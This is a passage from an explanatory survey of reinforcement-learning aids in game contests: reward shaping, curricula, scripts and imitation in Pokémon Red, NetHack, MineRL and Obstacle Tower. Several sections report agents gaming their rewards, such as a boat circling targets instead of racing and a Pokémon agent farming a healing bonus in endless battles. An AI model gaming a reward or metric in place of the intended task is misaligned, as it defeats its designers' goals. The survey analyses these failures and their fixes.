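An effective reinforcement-learning algorithm will therefore learn never to leave the room. Any bonus above about 0.06 has this effect, even though the door gives a reward of 1.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the same problem with a simulated bicycle. The agent received a reward for driving towards a goal but no penalty for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal.

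### Potential-based shaping

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns, on top of the task's own reward,

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

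Adding $F$ leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. The proof rests on a sum that telescopes. Over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in between is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it moves on, so the two cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero as $T$ grows, as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

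In a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) derives the same result from the Bellman equation, which defines a state's value in terms of the next state's. He points out that the shift holds for every policy $\pi$, with $V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$. A policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is therefore nearly optimal without it, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

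In the box room, let the potential be 0.1 while the box is on the target and zero otherwise, including after the agent has left. Pushing the box onto the target now adds 0.099 to the reward, and pushing it off subtracts 0.1. Every other move made while the box is on the target subtracts 0.001, except the last one through the door, which subtracts 0.1. An agent that circles for ever gets a discounted total of exactly zero, and one that leaves by the shortest route gets 0.94, the same as with no bonus. The first push onto the target still brings an immediate reward, so the search is as short as before.

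If the episode runs out of time while the box is on the target and the designer has forgotten to set the final potential to zero, the agent keeps part of the bonus and the guarantee no longer holds.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some task, though not necessarily in every task. For example, a repeatable bonus of 0.05 does no harm in the box room. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that are safe in a given task. But a designer has to know a task well to be sure that a bonus of another form is harmless, whereas the potential-based form is safe without that knowledge.

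The theorem covers which policy is best but not how quickly an agent will find it. Parr (2024) warns in *Shaping* that a badly chosen potential can misdirect exploration and slow learning.

### Starting near the end

The designer can also leave the reward unchanged and move the starting point farther from the goal in stages, as in the Door Key example. This is one kind of *curriculum*, a series of tasks that get gradually harder.

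In the box room, the agent could begin just below the open door, with the box already in place. A random move from there succeeds one time in four. Once the agent has learned that move, the designer starts it two squares away, then three, and so on back to the original position. Each stage adds one unknown move, which takes four attempts on average to find, so all seven stages take about 28 episodes and at most 112 moves. For a solution of $N$ moves, this method takes at most $2N(N+1)$ moves, which grows with the square of $N$, while the search from the original start grows as $4^N$.

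Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, applied this idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of ladders, keys and traps in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded one game of about 15 minutes and scored 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The agent began training near the end of that recording. Whenever at least 20 per cent of its attempts matched or beat the recorded score for the rest of the game, the program moved the starting point a little earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning.

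The agent used PPO to learn from the game's own points rather than by copying the recorded actions. The recording supplied places to start and a score to match. The finished agent scored 74,500, against 41,098 for the best earlier method, which imitated YouTube videos. It collected diamonds that the humans had missed and took advantage of the fact that a key reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known.

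The result came from a single training run of 50 billion frames on 128 graphics processors over two weeks, so nobody knows how reliably the method reaches that score. The policy was also fragile. When the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to about 10,000. They could not get the full curriculum to work on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

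Restarts also require more control over the game than imitation does. The program must be able to restore the game to any state in the recording, including details that the screen does not show. An emulator can do this by saving and reloading its memory, but a physical robot cannot, and a contest that runs its environment on a remote server may not allow it either. Some variants need resets but no recording. Salimans and Chen cite earlier robotics work that generated new starting states by taking random actions from existing ones, and Go-Explore later collected them through its own exploration.

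Starting on a chosen floor, as Obstacle Tower allows, requires much less, but it only helps an agent that is stuck on a late floor. If the hard part is a long puzzle within one floor, the agent still has to solve the puzzle from the beginning.

### Two contests in simulated running and walking

In the contests Learning to Run (2017) and AI for Prosthetics (2018), teams controlled the muscles of a simulated human body. The official rewards were dense, so teams seldom needed reward shaping to find a first reward. They used it mostly to discourage bad ways of moving that earned some reward and were hard to unlearn.

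*Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which agents had to cover as much ground as possible in ten simulated seconds, over obstacles whose positions the teams did not know. The objective also included a small penalty for straining ligaments, but a mistake made it far weaker than intended. The 442 teams scored between −0.81 and 45.97, and the organisers' sample agent scored 20.08.

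Several teams described their methods in a companion paper, *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018). The sixth-placed team, deepsense.ai, trained agents that walked or ran without ever bending one leg. After the team added a reward for keeping the knee angle within a set range, the gait improved and training went significantly faster. The team also tried a penalty for falling, which produced an extremely cautious agent that completed every episode but at a much lower average speed.

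Adam Stelmaszczyk and Piotr Jarosik, who came 22nd, penalised straight legs and a backward lean, rewarded speed instead of distance, and gave a reward of 0.01 for each time step to help the body take its first step. With an evolutionary algorithm, the skeleton learned to stand still for all 1,000 steps and scored around 10, the value of the time bonus alone. With PPO and the same kind of shaping, their best run covered 18.63 metres. Whether an agent learns to stand still for the bonus can depend on the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

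Teams could do well without shaping. The third-placed team, reason8.ai, reported no change to the reward except multiplying it by ten. It did use other knowledge about the task. Because the body is symmetrical, the team could double its training data by mirroring left and right. In its ablation, the best reward within the training time was 38.46 with every component and 30.90 without mirroring.

The body in AI for Prosthetics had an artificial lower right leg and had to follow a requested speed and direction that changed during the run. Kidziński, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, give the reward for each step as

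$$10 - (v_x-w_x)^2 - (v_z-w_z)^2 - 0.001\sum_i a_i^2$$

where $v$ is the body's velocity, $w$ the requested velocity and $a_i$ the activation of muscle $i$. Over 1,000 steps the maximum is 10,000. A body that simply stood still when asked to walk at the initial 1.25 metres per second would lose only about 1.6 points a step and finish with roughly 8,400. Most of the available points were thus a reward for staying upright, of the kind that Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik had added for themselves a year before. The top ten entries all scored between 9,809 and 9,981.

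The winning team, Firework, used a curriculum. When the team trained a policy from scratch at a fixed low speed, the body walked sideways, bumped along or dragged a leg. These gaits all earned almost the same reward, but the body tended to fall when the requested speed changed. The organisers cite Firework's entry as an example of two kinds of staged training, learning simple movements before combining them and retraining a policy for one speed to walk at another. The team finished 31 points ahead of the runner-up, but its entry also used large-scale parallel training and a special exploration method, so the lead can't be attributed to the curriculum alone.

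Human data saved a great deal of computing in this contest. The seventh-placed entry, which used measurements of human movement and imitation learning, needed 100 CPU-hours and scored 9,853. The largest amount any of the top ten reported was 130,000 CPU-hours. The teams reported these figures themselves and their entries differed in many ways, but a 1,300-fold gap is hard to attribute to those differences alone. Similar contests have continued, as *MyoChallenge 2025* (2026) shows.

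### Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red, a Game Boy role-playing game from 1996, poses the sparse-reward problem on a much longer scale. The player wanders through towns, forests and caves, fights battles with a team of creatures and follows a story, and reaching the second gym city takes skilled humans about 11,000 button presses. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on roughly the first fifth of the game, without demonstrations but with four added rewards:

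- 2 points for each completed event, such as beating a trainer or advancing a quest
- 0.005 for each map square visited for the first time in an episode
- up to 2.5 for restoring a creature's health, in proportion to the health gained
- 0.5 for each level of the team's creatures, falling to a quarter of that once their levels add up to more than 22

They also started the agent after the first quests, which involve walking back and forth between towns. It already owned Squirtle, a water creature with an advantage over the first gym leader, Brock. Each experiment consisted of five training runs, and they compared the agent with 30 playthroughs by skilled humans.

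| Player | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty, the second gym leader | Finished Bill's quest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skilled humans | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent with all four rewards | 99% | 85% | 27% | 11% |
| Without the level reward | 95% | 79% | 31% | 32% |
| Without the healing reward | 99% | 91% | 7% | 0% |
| Without the exploration reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exploration reward × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
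| Starting with Bulbasaur, all four rewards | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Starting with Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

The exploration reward made the largest difference. Without it, the agent visited an average of 35 squares and reached no milestones, even though it could still earn points for events. When the reward was ten times larger, the agent did little but explore, avoiding battles and menus to save time. One event was worth as much as 400 new squares at the normal rate, but only 40 at the higher rate. The agent could not collect the reward by walking in circles, because each square counted only once per episode, but even a bonus with this limit can draw an agent away from the task.

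The healing reward, which agents could collect repeatedly, led to the clearest exploit. Agents that started with Bulbasaur, a plant creature, learned to fight wild bats in a cave. Bulbasaur and the bat each drained health from the other, so the battle went on almost indefinitely and the agent earned a reward every time Bulbasaur recovered. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the standard Squirtle agent, and never reached Cerulean City. Some agents with other starting conditions fought near home and returned to the player's mother to be healed.

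This is because the formula rewards health gained but doesn't penalize health lost, so a cycle of injury and recovery produces a net reward. Restoring one creature from near zero to full health gives a reward of almost 2.5, more than the reward for an event in the story. A potential-based version, with total health as the potential, would have subtracted on each injury what it added on each recovery. It might also have taught the agent less about visiting healing centres, which became useful as places to resume after a defeat. When the researchers removed the healing reward, the agents almost stopped visiting the centres.

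An agent can also make a poor choice because it brings a reward slightly sooner. In one experiment, an agent allowed to choose its first creature consistently picked Charmander, a poor match for Brock, because reaching Charmander took one or two fewer steps than reaching the others. The fight with Brock was more than 3,000 steps away, well beyond the effective horizon of about 333 steps given by the discount factor of 0.997.

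No agent reached the third gym, where a tree blocks the way and the player must cut it down. Cutting it down requires a particular item, a creature able to use it and a sequence of menu choices that nothing earlier in the game requires. Pleines and colleagues expect that an agent would need another added reward to learn this. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) also adds a dense, layered reward for the game's opening tasks, along with a separate mechanism that discourages repetitive loops and pointless menu presses.

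### Does shaping give away the solution?

Critics of shaping object that it builds the solution into the reward. With a bonus for the target in the box room, the agent no longer has to discover which object matters or where it belongs, only which moves to make. Deepsense.ai's reward drew on the knowledge that runners bend their knees. The event rewards in Pokémon Red follow the story step by step, and Pleines and colleagues themselves compare them to breadcrumbs.

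This objection also applies to potential-based shaping. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag it had collected correctly. The shaping left the optimal policy unchanged but gave the agent information about the order that it would otherwise have had to discover. In the extreme case, the designer sets each state's potential to its optimal value, and the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one whose value estimates start at the potential. Potential-based shaping therefore gives an agent prior knowledge, much as pretrained weights do.

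Defenders reply that somebody has to design every reward. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* separates the designer's goals from the reward that the agent receives, and treats choosing the reward as an optimisation problem whose best solution may differ from those goals. As with MineRL's intermediate rewards, it is not always clear whether a reward is part of the task or help with it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. OpenAI had used the game's own score, which rewards hitting targets but not progress round the course. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, nevertheless class those points as a shaping reward, because the intended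 goal was to finish the race.

Every reward reflects human judgement, but in a contest it is still useful to distinguish the official reward from bonuses that teams add. A bonus that one team added can explain why it beat another, while the official reward cannot, because all entrants share it. The official score also limits the damage from exploiting a bonus, since an agent that stands still to collect one will do badly on the leaderboard.

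Bonus rewards differ widely in how much of the solution they specify. A reward for visiting new squares could work in many games, while one based on a list of Pokémon story events is useless outside Pokémon. Reward shaping can take an agent far without demonstrations, as with the Obstacle Tower agent that reached 23.6 floors, but such results come from the algorithm and its bonuses together. In Pokémon Red, PPO learned to win battles and cross a maze-like cave, but it did neither when the designers removed the exploration reward.

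## Hand-picked actions, built-in perception and scripted behaviour

Added rewards and chosen starting points still leave the agent to work out its own behaviour. Designers can also supply some or all of that behaviour. The smallest intervention is to shorten the list of actions. Designers can go further by controlling which actions are available at each moment, building detectors that identify what the agent is looking at, or scripting single stages of a task. At the extreme, they write the whole policy by hand and train nothing.

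### Fewer actions

The case for action reduction is that an agent choosing at random is more likely to produce a particular sequence when it has fewer actions to choose from. An agent in Obstacle Tower has 54 actions. If it picks uniformly at random, it produces a particular sequence of ten actions with probability 54<sup>−10</sup>, or about 1 in 2.1 × 10<sup>17</sup>. If the designer leaves it only six actions, the probability is 6<sup>−10</sup>, or about 1 in 6.0 × 10<sup>7</sup>, which is about 3.5 billion times higher.

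The real gain is far smaller, because an agent rarely needs one particular sequence. Obstacle Tower's 54 actions combine three options for walking (forward, back or neither), three for sidestepping, three for turning and two for jumping. In a wide corridor, several of these combinations do equally well. If $k$ of the $n$ available actions are good enough at each of ten steps, random play succeeds with probability

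$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{10}$$

Suppose six of the 54 actions are good enough and one of them is on the short list of six. Random play then succeeds once in 3.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> attempts with the full list and once in 6.0 × 10<sup>7</sup> with the short list, a gain of only about 58-fold. If any action that includes a step forward is good enough, 18 of the 54 qualify, and a short list with two forward actions out of six gives the same odds as the full list. Routes of different lengths may also succeed, and the agent stops choosing uniformly once it begins to learn.

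A short list of actions can also rule out good play. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) gave a NetHack agent the game's full set of actions, unlike most earlier researchers. The agent discovered a three-key combination that makes the character wait and heal for 99 steps. The combination uses number keys, so the agent could not have found it if a designer had removed them as useless.

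### Actions that depend on the situation

Masking removes an action only while it is impossible or pointless. The program sets that action's probability to zero and rescales the others. Masking is particularly useful in NetHack, where the same key can apply a tool at one moment and select a menu item the next.

To throw something in NetHack, a player presses "t", then the letter of an item, then a direction. With 113 keys to choose from, random play produces a particular throw once in 113<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.4 million, attempts. If the designer's code reads the prompt after the first key and offers only, say, the three items that can be thrown, and then only the eight directions, the odds improve to 1 in 113 × 3 × 8, or 1 in 2,712. The agent still has to learn when and what to throw, but not how the menus work.

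Kakao Brain, which came second among the neural entries in the NetHack Challenge, did something similar. Hambro and colleagues report that its network had separate outputs for the type of action, the direction, the item to use, the item to pick up and the spell. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* describes code that reads the options in an open menu and turns a choice such as "option 2" into the right keystroke. With this help, the agent learned to pick up the required gem from a stack of two in random order in a small test level. In the full game, a package of such changes helped only modestly, which suggests that menus were not the main obstacle.

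### Built-in perception

A designer can also give the agent a classifier that identifies what it is looking at, as Alex Nichol did in Obstacle Tower. KAIROS, the team that won the first MineRL BASALT contest in 2021, built a similar one for Minecraft. The team labelled 81,888 images from recorded human games (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*). It used 12 labels for useful sights, such as a cave, a mountain or animals in a pen, and a thirteenth for images that showed nothing relevant. It then trained a neural network to predict the labels from the 64 × 64 pixel view.

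People chose which sights the network learned to recognise. One label marked flat, open ground of about six blocks by six, because a player can build a house or an animal pen there. An agent that learned only from reward would have had to discover for itself that such ground is useful for building.

KAIROS also needed to track its agent's position, but the rules did not let it read coordinates from the game. The team looked up the walking speed on a Minecraft wiki, 4.317 metres per second, which is 0.216 metres per frame at 20 frames per second. The program could then estimate the agent's position by adding up its steps and turns, which allowed the agent to return to animals it had passed. The estimate drifted whenever the agent walked into an obstacle, because the program kept counting steps while the agent was not moving.

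An agent with less detailed input can still perform better. The organisers' first baseline for the NetHack Challenge received the exact identity of each symbol on the map. Another team, Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, published a baseline that drew the map as a colour picture and so lost details such as the exact type of monster. This second baseline had a mean score of about 700, against about 400 for the first, according to Hambro and colleagues. The two also used different learning algorithms, so the picture may not explain the higher score.

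### Scripts for part of the task

Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, tested five methods used in contests on one standard agent, a deep Q-network. The methods were reward shaping, curricula, scripted actions, manual hierarchy and modified actions. In a *manual hierarchy*, a hand-written rule divides the task into parts and a separate network learns each one. With *modified actions*, the program can override the agent's choices during training and store the corrected actions in the replay buffer, but it makes no corrections during testing.

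The Minecraft experiments used the MineRL Diamond task. Reward shaping gave a reward for every needed copy of an item instead of only the first. The hierarchy assigned one network to each item, and the scripts replaced the crafting networks with fixed sequences of actions. Each agent had five training runs, with 200 test episodes per run.

| Agent | Mean score | Best run | Best single episode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
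| Deep Q-network | 3.8 | 5.4 | 35 |
| With reward shaping and hierarchy | 4.5 | 5.4 | 99 |
| With scripted crafting as well | 33.5 | 41.4 | 547 |

On the contest's reward scale, 35 points correspond to reaching stone, 99 to a stone pickaxe and 547 to an iron pickaxe, the last item before the diamond. Reward shaping and hierarchy together raised the mean score by less than the typical variation between runs, while adding the scripts multiplied it by seven.

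Part of that jump comes from rewards the script collects itself. The planks, stick, crafting table and wooden pickaxe are together worth 18 points, and an agent with enough logs can make all of them by following fixed instructions. The networks had to learn to gather wood and later stone. The experiment doesn't show what scripting would add without the hierarchy, because every agent with scripts also had the hierarchy. It also doesn't measure the effect of simplifying the list of actions, since all three agents had a simplified list from the start.

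The results in the other two games were less consistent. In the shooting game Doom, the agent chose from 66 actions and had to kill enemies that kept appearing. Kanervisto and colleagues added a reward of 0.1 for hitting an enemy or picking something up, made the agent fire during training whenever an enemy was in its sights, and used one network for fighting and another for moving around. The separate networks alone raised the average score from below one to about three, but they describe only the combination of all three methods as a significant improvement.

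In simulated football against a scripted team, a curriculum of gradually stronger opponents helped. Using separate networks for playing with and without the ball did not help, and it made the curriculum less effective. The researchers suggest that dividing the training between two networks left each with too little experience to learn from. The same kind of help can therefore improve results in one game and harm them in another, even with the same learning algorithm.

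### The NetHack Challenge

The NetHack Challenge of 2021 compared scripted, learned and mixed agents under the same rules. Hambro and colleagues report 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions over 144 days. Its four prize tracks were for the best agent overall, the best that made substantial use of a neural network, the best without one, and the best from an academic or independent team.

The arrangements, if anything, favoured the neural entries, since teams in that track could start from two ready-made baselines. Teams scripting their agents began with nothing and often wrote many thousands of lines of code. Scripted agents still took the first three places overall, and neural-track entries took the next three. The winner, AutoAscend, set a record with a median score of 5,300.

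That was nearly three times the median of the best neural-track entry, RAPH, which depended heavily on rules. RAPH's network took over only when a hostile monster was in view. It then chose among 19 actions: eight moves or close attacks in different directions, eight ranged attacks, waiting, praying, and engraving "Elbereth", a word that scares off some monsters. Kakao Brain trained its network from random weights with reinforcement learning, but it trained separate agents with their own shaped rewards for five difficult starting characters.

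*NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap between scripted and neural agents at more than fourfold. The threefold and fourfold figures probably come from comparisons with different agents. A threefold gap implies a median of about 1,800 for RAPH, while a gap of more than fourfold implies a median below about 1,300, which would fit a comparison with agents that had fewer hand-written parts. The best entry that learned purely from data was Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, which came third in the neural track. Despite its name, it was a fairly small network trained by reinforcement learning, not a language model.

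The NetHack Challenge's *NeurIPS 2021 Report* says that the scripted teams often had extensive machine-learning experience, and that both winning scripted teams had first meant to enter the neural track. They switched because their scripts improved faster. This is better evidence for scripts than the ranking alone, because it comes from people who had tried a neural approach.

All the agents were still far from winning the game, and none did so in more than half a million test games. A winning player can finish with as few as 12,200 points, but the average among human winners is 6.98 million. AutoAscend's results depended heavily on its starting character. One in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, a strong fighter, scored above 30,000.

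The scoring rule probably affected the strategies too. Median score determined the ranking, so teams had a reason to improve their results with weak characters. Several agents stayed on the first levels and killed easy monsters, which kept weak characters alive and earned points but brought them no closer to winning. The gap in median score therefore partly measures how well each agent collected points near the entrance.

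### How AutoAscend works

AutoAscend keeps a detailed record of the game and uses it to choose among hand-written strategies. NetHack shows only one dungeon level at a time, so the program stores information about the others, including where the staircases lead, where it found altars and shops, and how old each corpse is. It also works out what unidentified objects might be, for example from the price a shopkeeper asks.

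Each strategy has a starting condition and a procedure, and a more urgent strategy can interrupt it. If a monster appears while the agent is exploring, the program switches to fighting, then to emergency healing if the agent's health falls too low. Piterbarg and colleagues count eleven main strategies under a central controller. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the overall plan is to stay on the first level until the character reaches experience level 8 and then descend quickly.

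For fighting, the team reduced the keyboard commands to 34 options. The agent can move, strike, shoot or fire a magic wand in any of eight directions, write "Elbereth", or wait. A hand-written formula scores each option, and the program chooses the one with the highest score. The formula's damage estimates come from NetHack's source code and a fan-written wiki.

The agent follows three rules for food. It eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If it finds none, it eats stored rations once it is hungry. As a last resort, it prays when it is about to faint, but never within 500 turns of its previous prayer. These rules made a large difference for characters who are poor at fighting, but the agent still fainted from hunger in 93 per cent of its games in the final evaluation.

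AutoAscend has a dedicated solver for Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon in which the player pushes boulders into holes. Such puzzles are very hard for an agent that explores at random, but a program with the rules built in can plan the moves in advance. The solver also checks that no monster is in the way before a push that could trap the character. The published code also contains tables of objects and map symbols with their meanings. Little of this built-in knowledge would be useful in any other game.

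Such knowledge can also go out of date. Hambro and colleagues note that earlier NetHack bots often relied on bugs or weaknesses that the game's developers later removed.

### Training networks on AutoAscend's play

If a script plays better than a trained network, researchers can train the network on the script's games. In Bot Bowl, cloning a script had provided a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Piterbarg and colleagues tried this with AutoAscend. They recorded about 110,000 games (3.2 billion steps) and modified the program to note which strategy had produced each action.

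Some of their networks used these notes. They first predicted which strategy AutoAscend would be following, then chose an action with a part of the network reserved for that strategy. Each network trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor, in six separate runs. In the table below, an LSTM is a network that carries a memory from step to step, and a transformer is the type of network behind modern language models.

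| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM, cloning | 658 | 403 |
| LSTM, cloning with strategy notes | 931 | 614 |
| Transformer and LSTM, cloning | 1,318 | 914 |
| LSTM, cloning and reinforcement learning | 1,204 | 779 |
| LSTM with strategy notes, cloning and reinforcement learning | 1,551 | 972 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 4,918 |

The best network reached about a fifth of its teacher's median. The strategy notes clearly helped the LSTM. Enlarging the corresponding part of the network without the notes did not help, so the improvement came from the information in them. The notes made the transformer version worse when it learned by cloning alone, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

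More data and larger networks did not close the gap. The mean score levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of recorded games rose towards 100,000, and a transformer with twice as many weights did worse than the smaller one. But 48 hours on one processor is a short training run by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show what scores cloning could reach with much more computing.

There are good reasons to expect difficulty, though. AutoAscend's choices depend on its record of earlier levels, while the network sees only the screen and has to learn what to remember. The recorded games also have a median length of about 27,500 steps. A network that made a serious mistake once in 10,000 steps would still make nearly three in a game of that length, and one can be enough to kill the character.

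Later agents have done much better. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), a network learned by cloning, then improved through reinforcement learning with a method that kept it from forgetting what it had copied, and reached a mean score of 10,588. Networks that went through reinforcement learning without this method, or trained from scratch, almost never left the first level. The mean of 10,588 is higher than AutoAscend's 8,556, but the network always played a human Monk, one of the easier characters, while AutoAscend's mean covers all characters.

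In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents for 30 billion steps without recorded play. One policy learned to raise the score and another to restore health, while a controller learned which to use and for how long. This agent outscored ordinary PPO agents, but the gain required both the hand-chosen health reward and this structure. Adding the health reward to an ordinary agent did not help, and neither did a controller whose policies all learned from the score alone.

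In 2026, Matthews and colleagues extended this approach to 40 billion steps and five rewards. The main reward was for revealing new parts of the map, which an agent cannot keep earning by killing weak monsters on the first level. The others were for going back up a level, wearing better armour, eating and gaining experience. Their controller could vary the mix of rewards during a game. The agent regularly explored both early branches of the dungeon and found the Sokoban branch about twice as often as the next best agent. The researchers traced the advantage to better exploration rather than longer-term planning.

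None of these experiments repeats the 2021 contest, with its mixture of characters and median score, so they do not show whether a trained agent would now beat AutoAscend there. An undated page, BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, still describes a hand-coded agent as the best. In April 2026, Matthews and colleagues knew of no program that had won the game. Recent work also uses language models, as in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) and *Agent Plasticity* (2026), where a model plays through a controller that blocks risky prayers.

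### MineRL BASALT

NetHack gives every agent a score, however imperfect, but MineRL BASALT had no reward function. Its four tasks in 2021 were to find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall and take a picture of it, put animals in a pen next to a village house, and build a house in the style of a village. People watched videos of two agents doing the same task and decided which had done better (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). A rating system called TrueSkill turned thousands of these judgements into scores.

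The teams worked from written descriptions and some human recordings. They could use any approach, and the organisers retrained the leading entries using at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback. About 300 people registered, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks.

KAIROS won with a mixture of learning and scripting. It learned a navigation policy by cloning human players' movements, and combined it with its detector, its position estimate and a *state machine*, a hand-written plan for which behaviour to use at each stage. In the cave task, the agent explored with the cloned policy until its detector indicated with high confidence that it was inside a cave. A script then made it throw a snowball to signal the end of the episode. The scripts for building the pen and the house repeated actions taken from human recordings.

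Goecks and colleagues later compared this hybrid with two alternatives and with human players. One agent used only behavioural cloning. The other, which they call engineered, replaced the cloned movement policy with random exploration but kept everything else. Seven people made 268 comparisons. The ratings for how well each agent completed the task were as follows:

| Task | Cloned | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
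|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Animal pen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| House | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| All tasks | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |

The hybrid fairly clearly outperformed pure cloning, but it's uncertain whether it was better than the engineered agent. Over all tasks, the hybrid and the engineered agent differ by 1.3 points, and each rating has an uncertainty of about 1.4. The engineered agent did better in the house task. It still used the detector trained on labelled images, so the comparison mainly tests whether cloned movement is better than random movement. It provides little evidence about how well an agent with no learned parts would do.

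The judges also rated the hybrid as more human-like than the agent that had learned only from humans, at 26.9 versus 20.1. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to the hybrid's script for getting out of water. The cloned agent tended to get stuck, which looks unnatural even if its individual movements are human-like.

KAIROS won the contest only narrowly, with an average score of 0.67 to second-placed obsidian's 0.61, and it owed its lead to one task. It scored 2.81 for the waterfall and between −0.23 and 0.15 for the other three tasks. Without the waterfall, its average would have been about −0.05, against 0.74 for obsidian and 0.69 for third-placed NotYourRL. Obsidian used the same imitation-learning method in every task, with little built-in knowledge of Minecraft beyond a simplified list of actions.

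NotYourRL tried to learn the missing reward instead. The team trained a network to predict which of two video clips was better, using automatic rules such as preferring human play to the agent's. The network was right more than 80 per cent of the time, but training on its predictions did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted a version trained only by imitation.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the 2022 contest, which kept the human judges and the TrueSkill ranking but focused on adapting pretrained models with human feedback.

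### Which parts are worth scripting

Scripts are most useful for steps that are rare but easy to specify exactly, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe in Minecraft. The actions are the same in every world, so a fixed sequence works on the first attempt in a new one. A learning agent can practise the step only after it has gathered the materials, and it may forget the sequence while learning something else.

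Recognising a tree is the opposite case. The agent's view contains 12,288 colour values, and trees look different depending on distance, light and what is in front of them. But every game supplies thousands of images to learn from, and mistakes rarely matter much because the agent can correct its direction a moment later. The MineRL team X3 divided the work this way in 2021.

This also helps to explain why scripts did so well in NetHack. The game shows monsters and objects as text symbols, so a program can read most of what it needs without learning to interpret images, which is where neural networks have the greatest advantage. The program still needs hundreds of exact facts about food, prayer and equipment, many of which matter only occasionally. In Minecraft, an agent has to interpret images before it can apply such facts.

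Some problems don't fit neatly into the division between exact rules and perception. Fighting in NetHack involves no difficult images, but the best move depends on many things at once, including the positions of several monsters, the shape of the room and the character's health. RAPH used learning for this part. AutoAscend used a hand-written formula, but its developers thought that a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same 34 options had great potential to improve it.

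A script also depends on whatever triggers it. KAIROS ends the cave task with a single reliable action, throwing a snowball, but if the detector misclassifies a dark hillside as the inside of a cave, the agent throws the snowball there and the episode ends in failure.

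## Obstacle Tower with and without human demonstrations

The Obstacle Tower Challenge is the closest available test of whether agents need human demonstrations. Some entrants trained their agents on recorded play and others did not, and Unity scored all the agents on the same five hidden towers. Two research groups also published accounts of agents that learned without recordings. The agents also differed in their rewards, actions, networks and amount of training, so the ranking alone can't show whether demonstrations were necessary. The kinds of help that got some agents past a box-pushing puzzle on floor 10, where many others got stuck, are more informative.

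### Baselines and human players

Juliani and colleagues trained two standard algorithms for 20 million steps each on 100 towers and tested them on five new ones. Rainbow completed 3.4 floors on average, and PPO completed 0.8. None of the agents trained on varied towers learned to deal with the locked doors that begin on floor 5. Floor numbers start at zero, so an agent that always gets stuck on that floor scores 5. The researchers suggest that the agents needed memory to keep track of which doors they had found locked.

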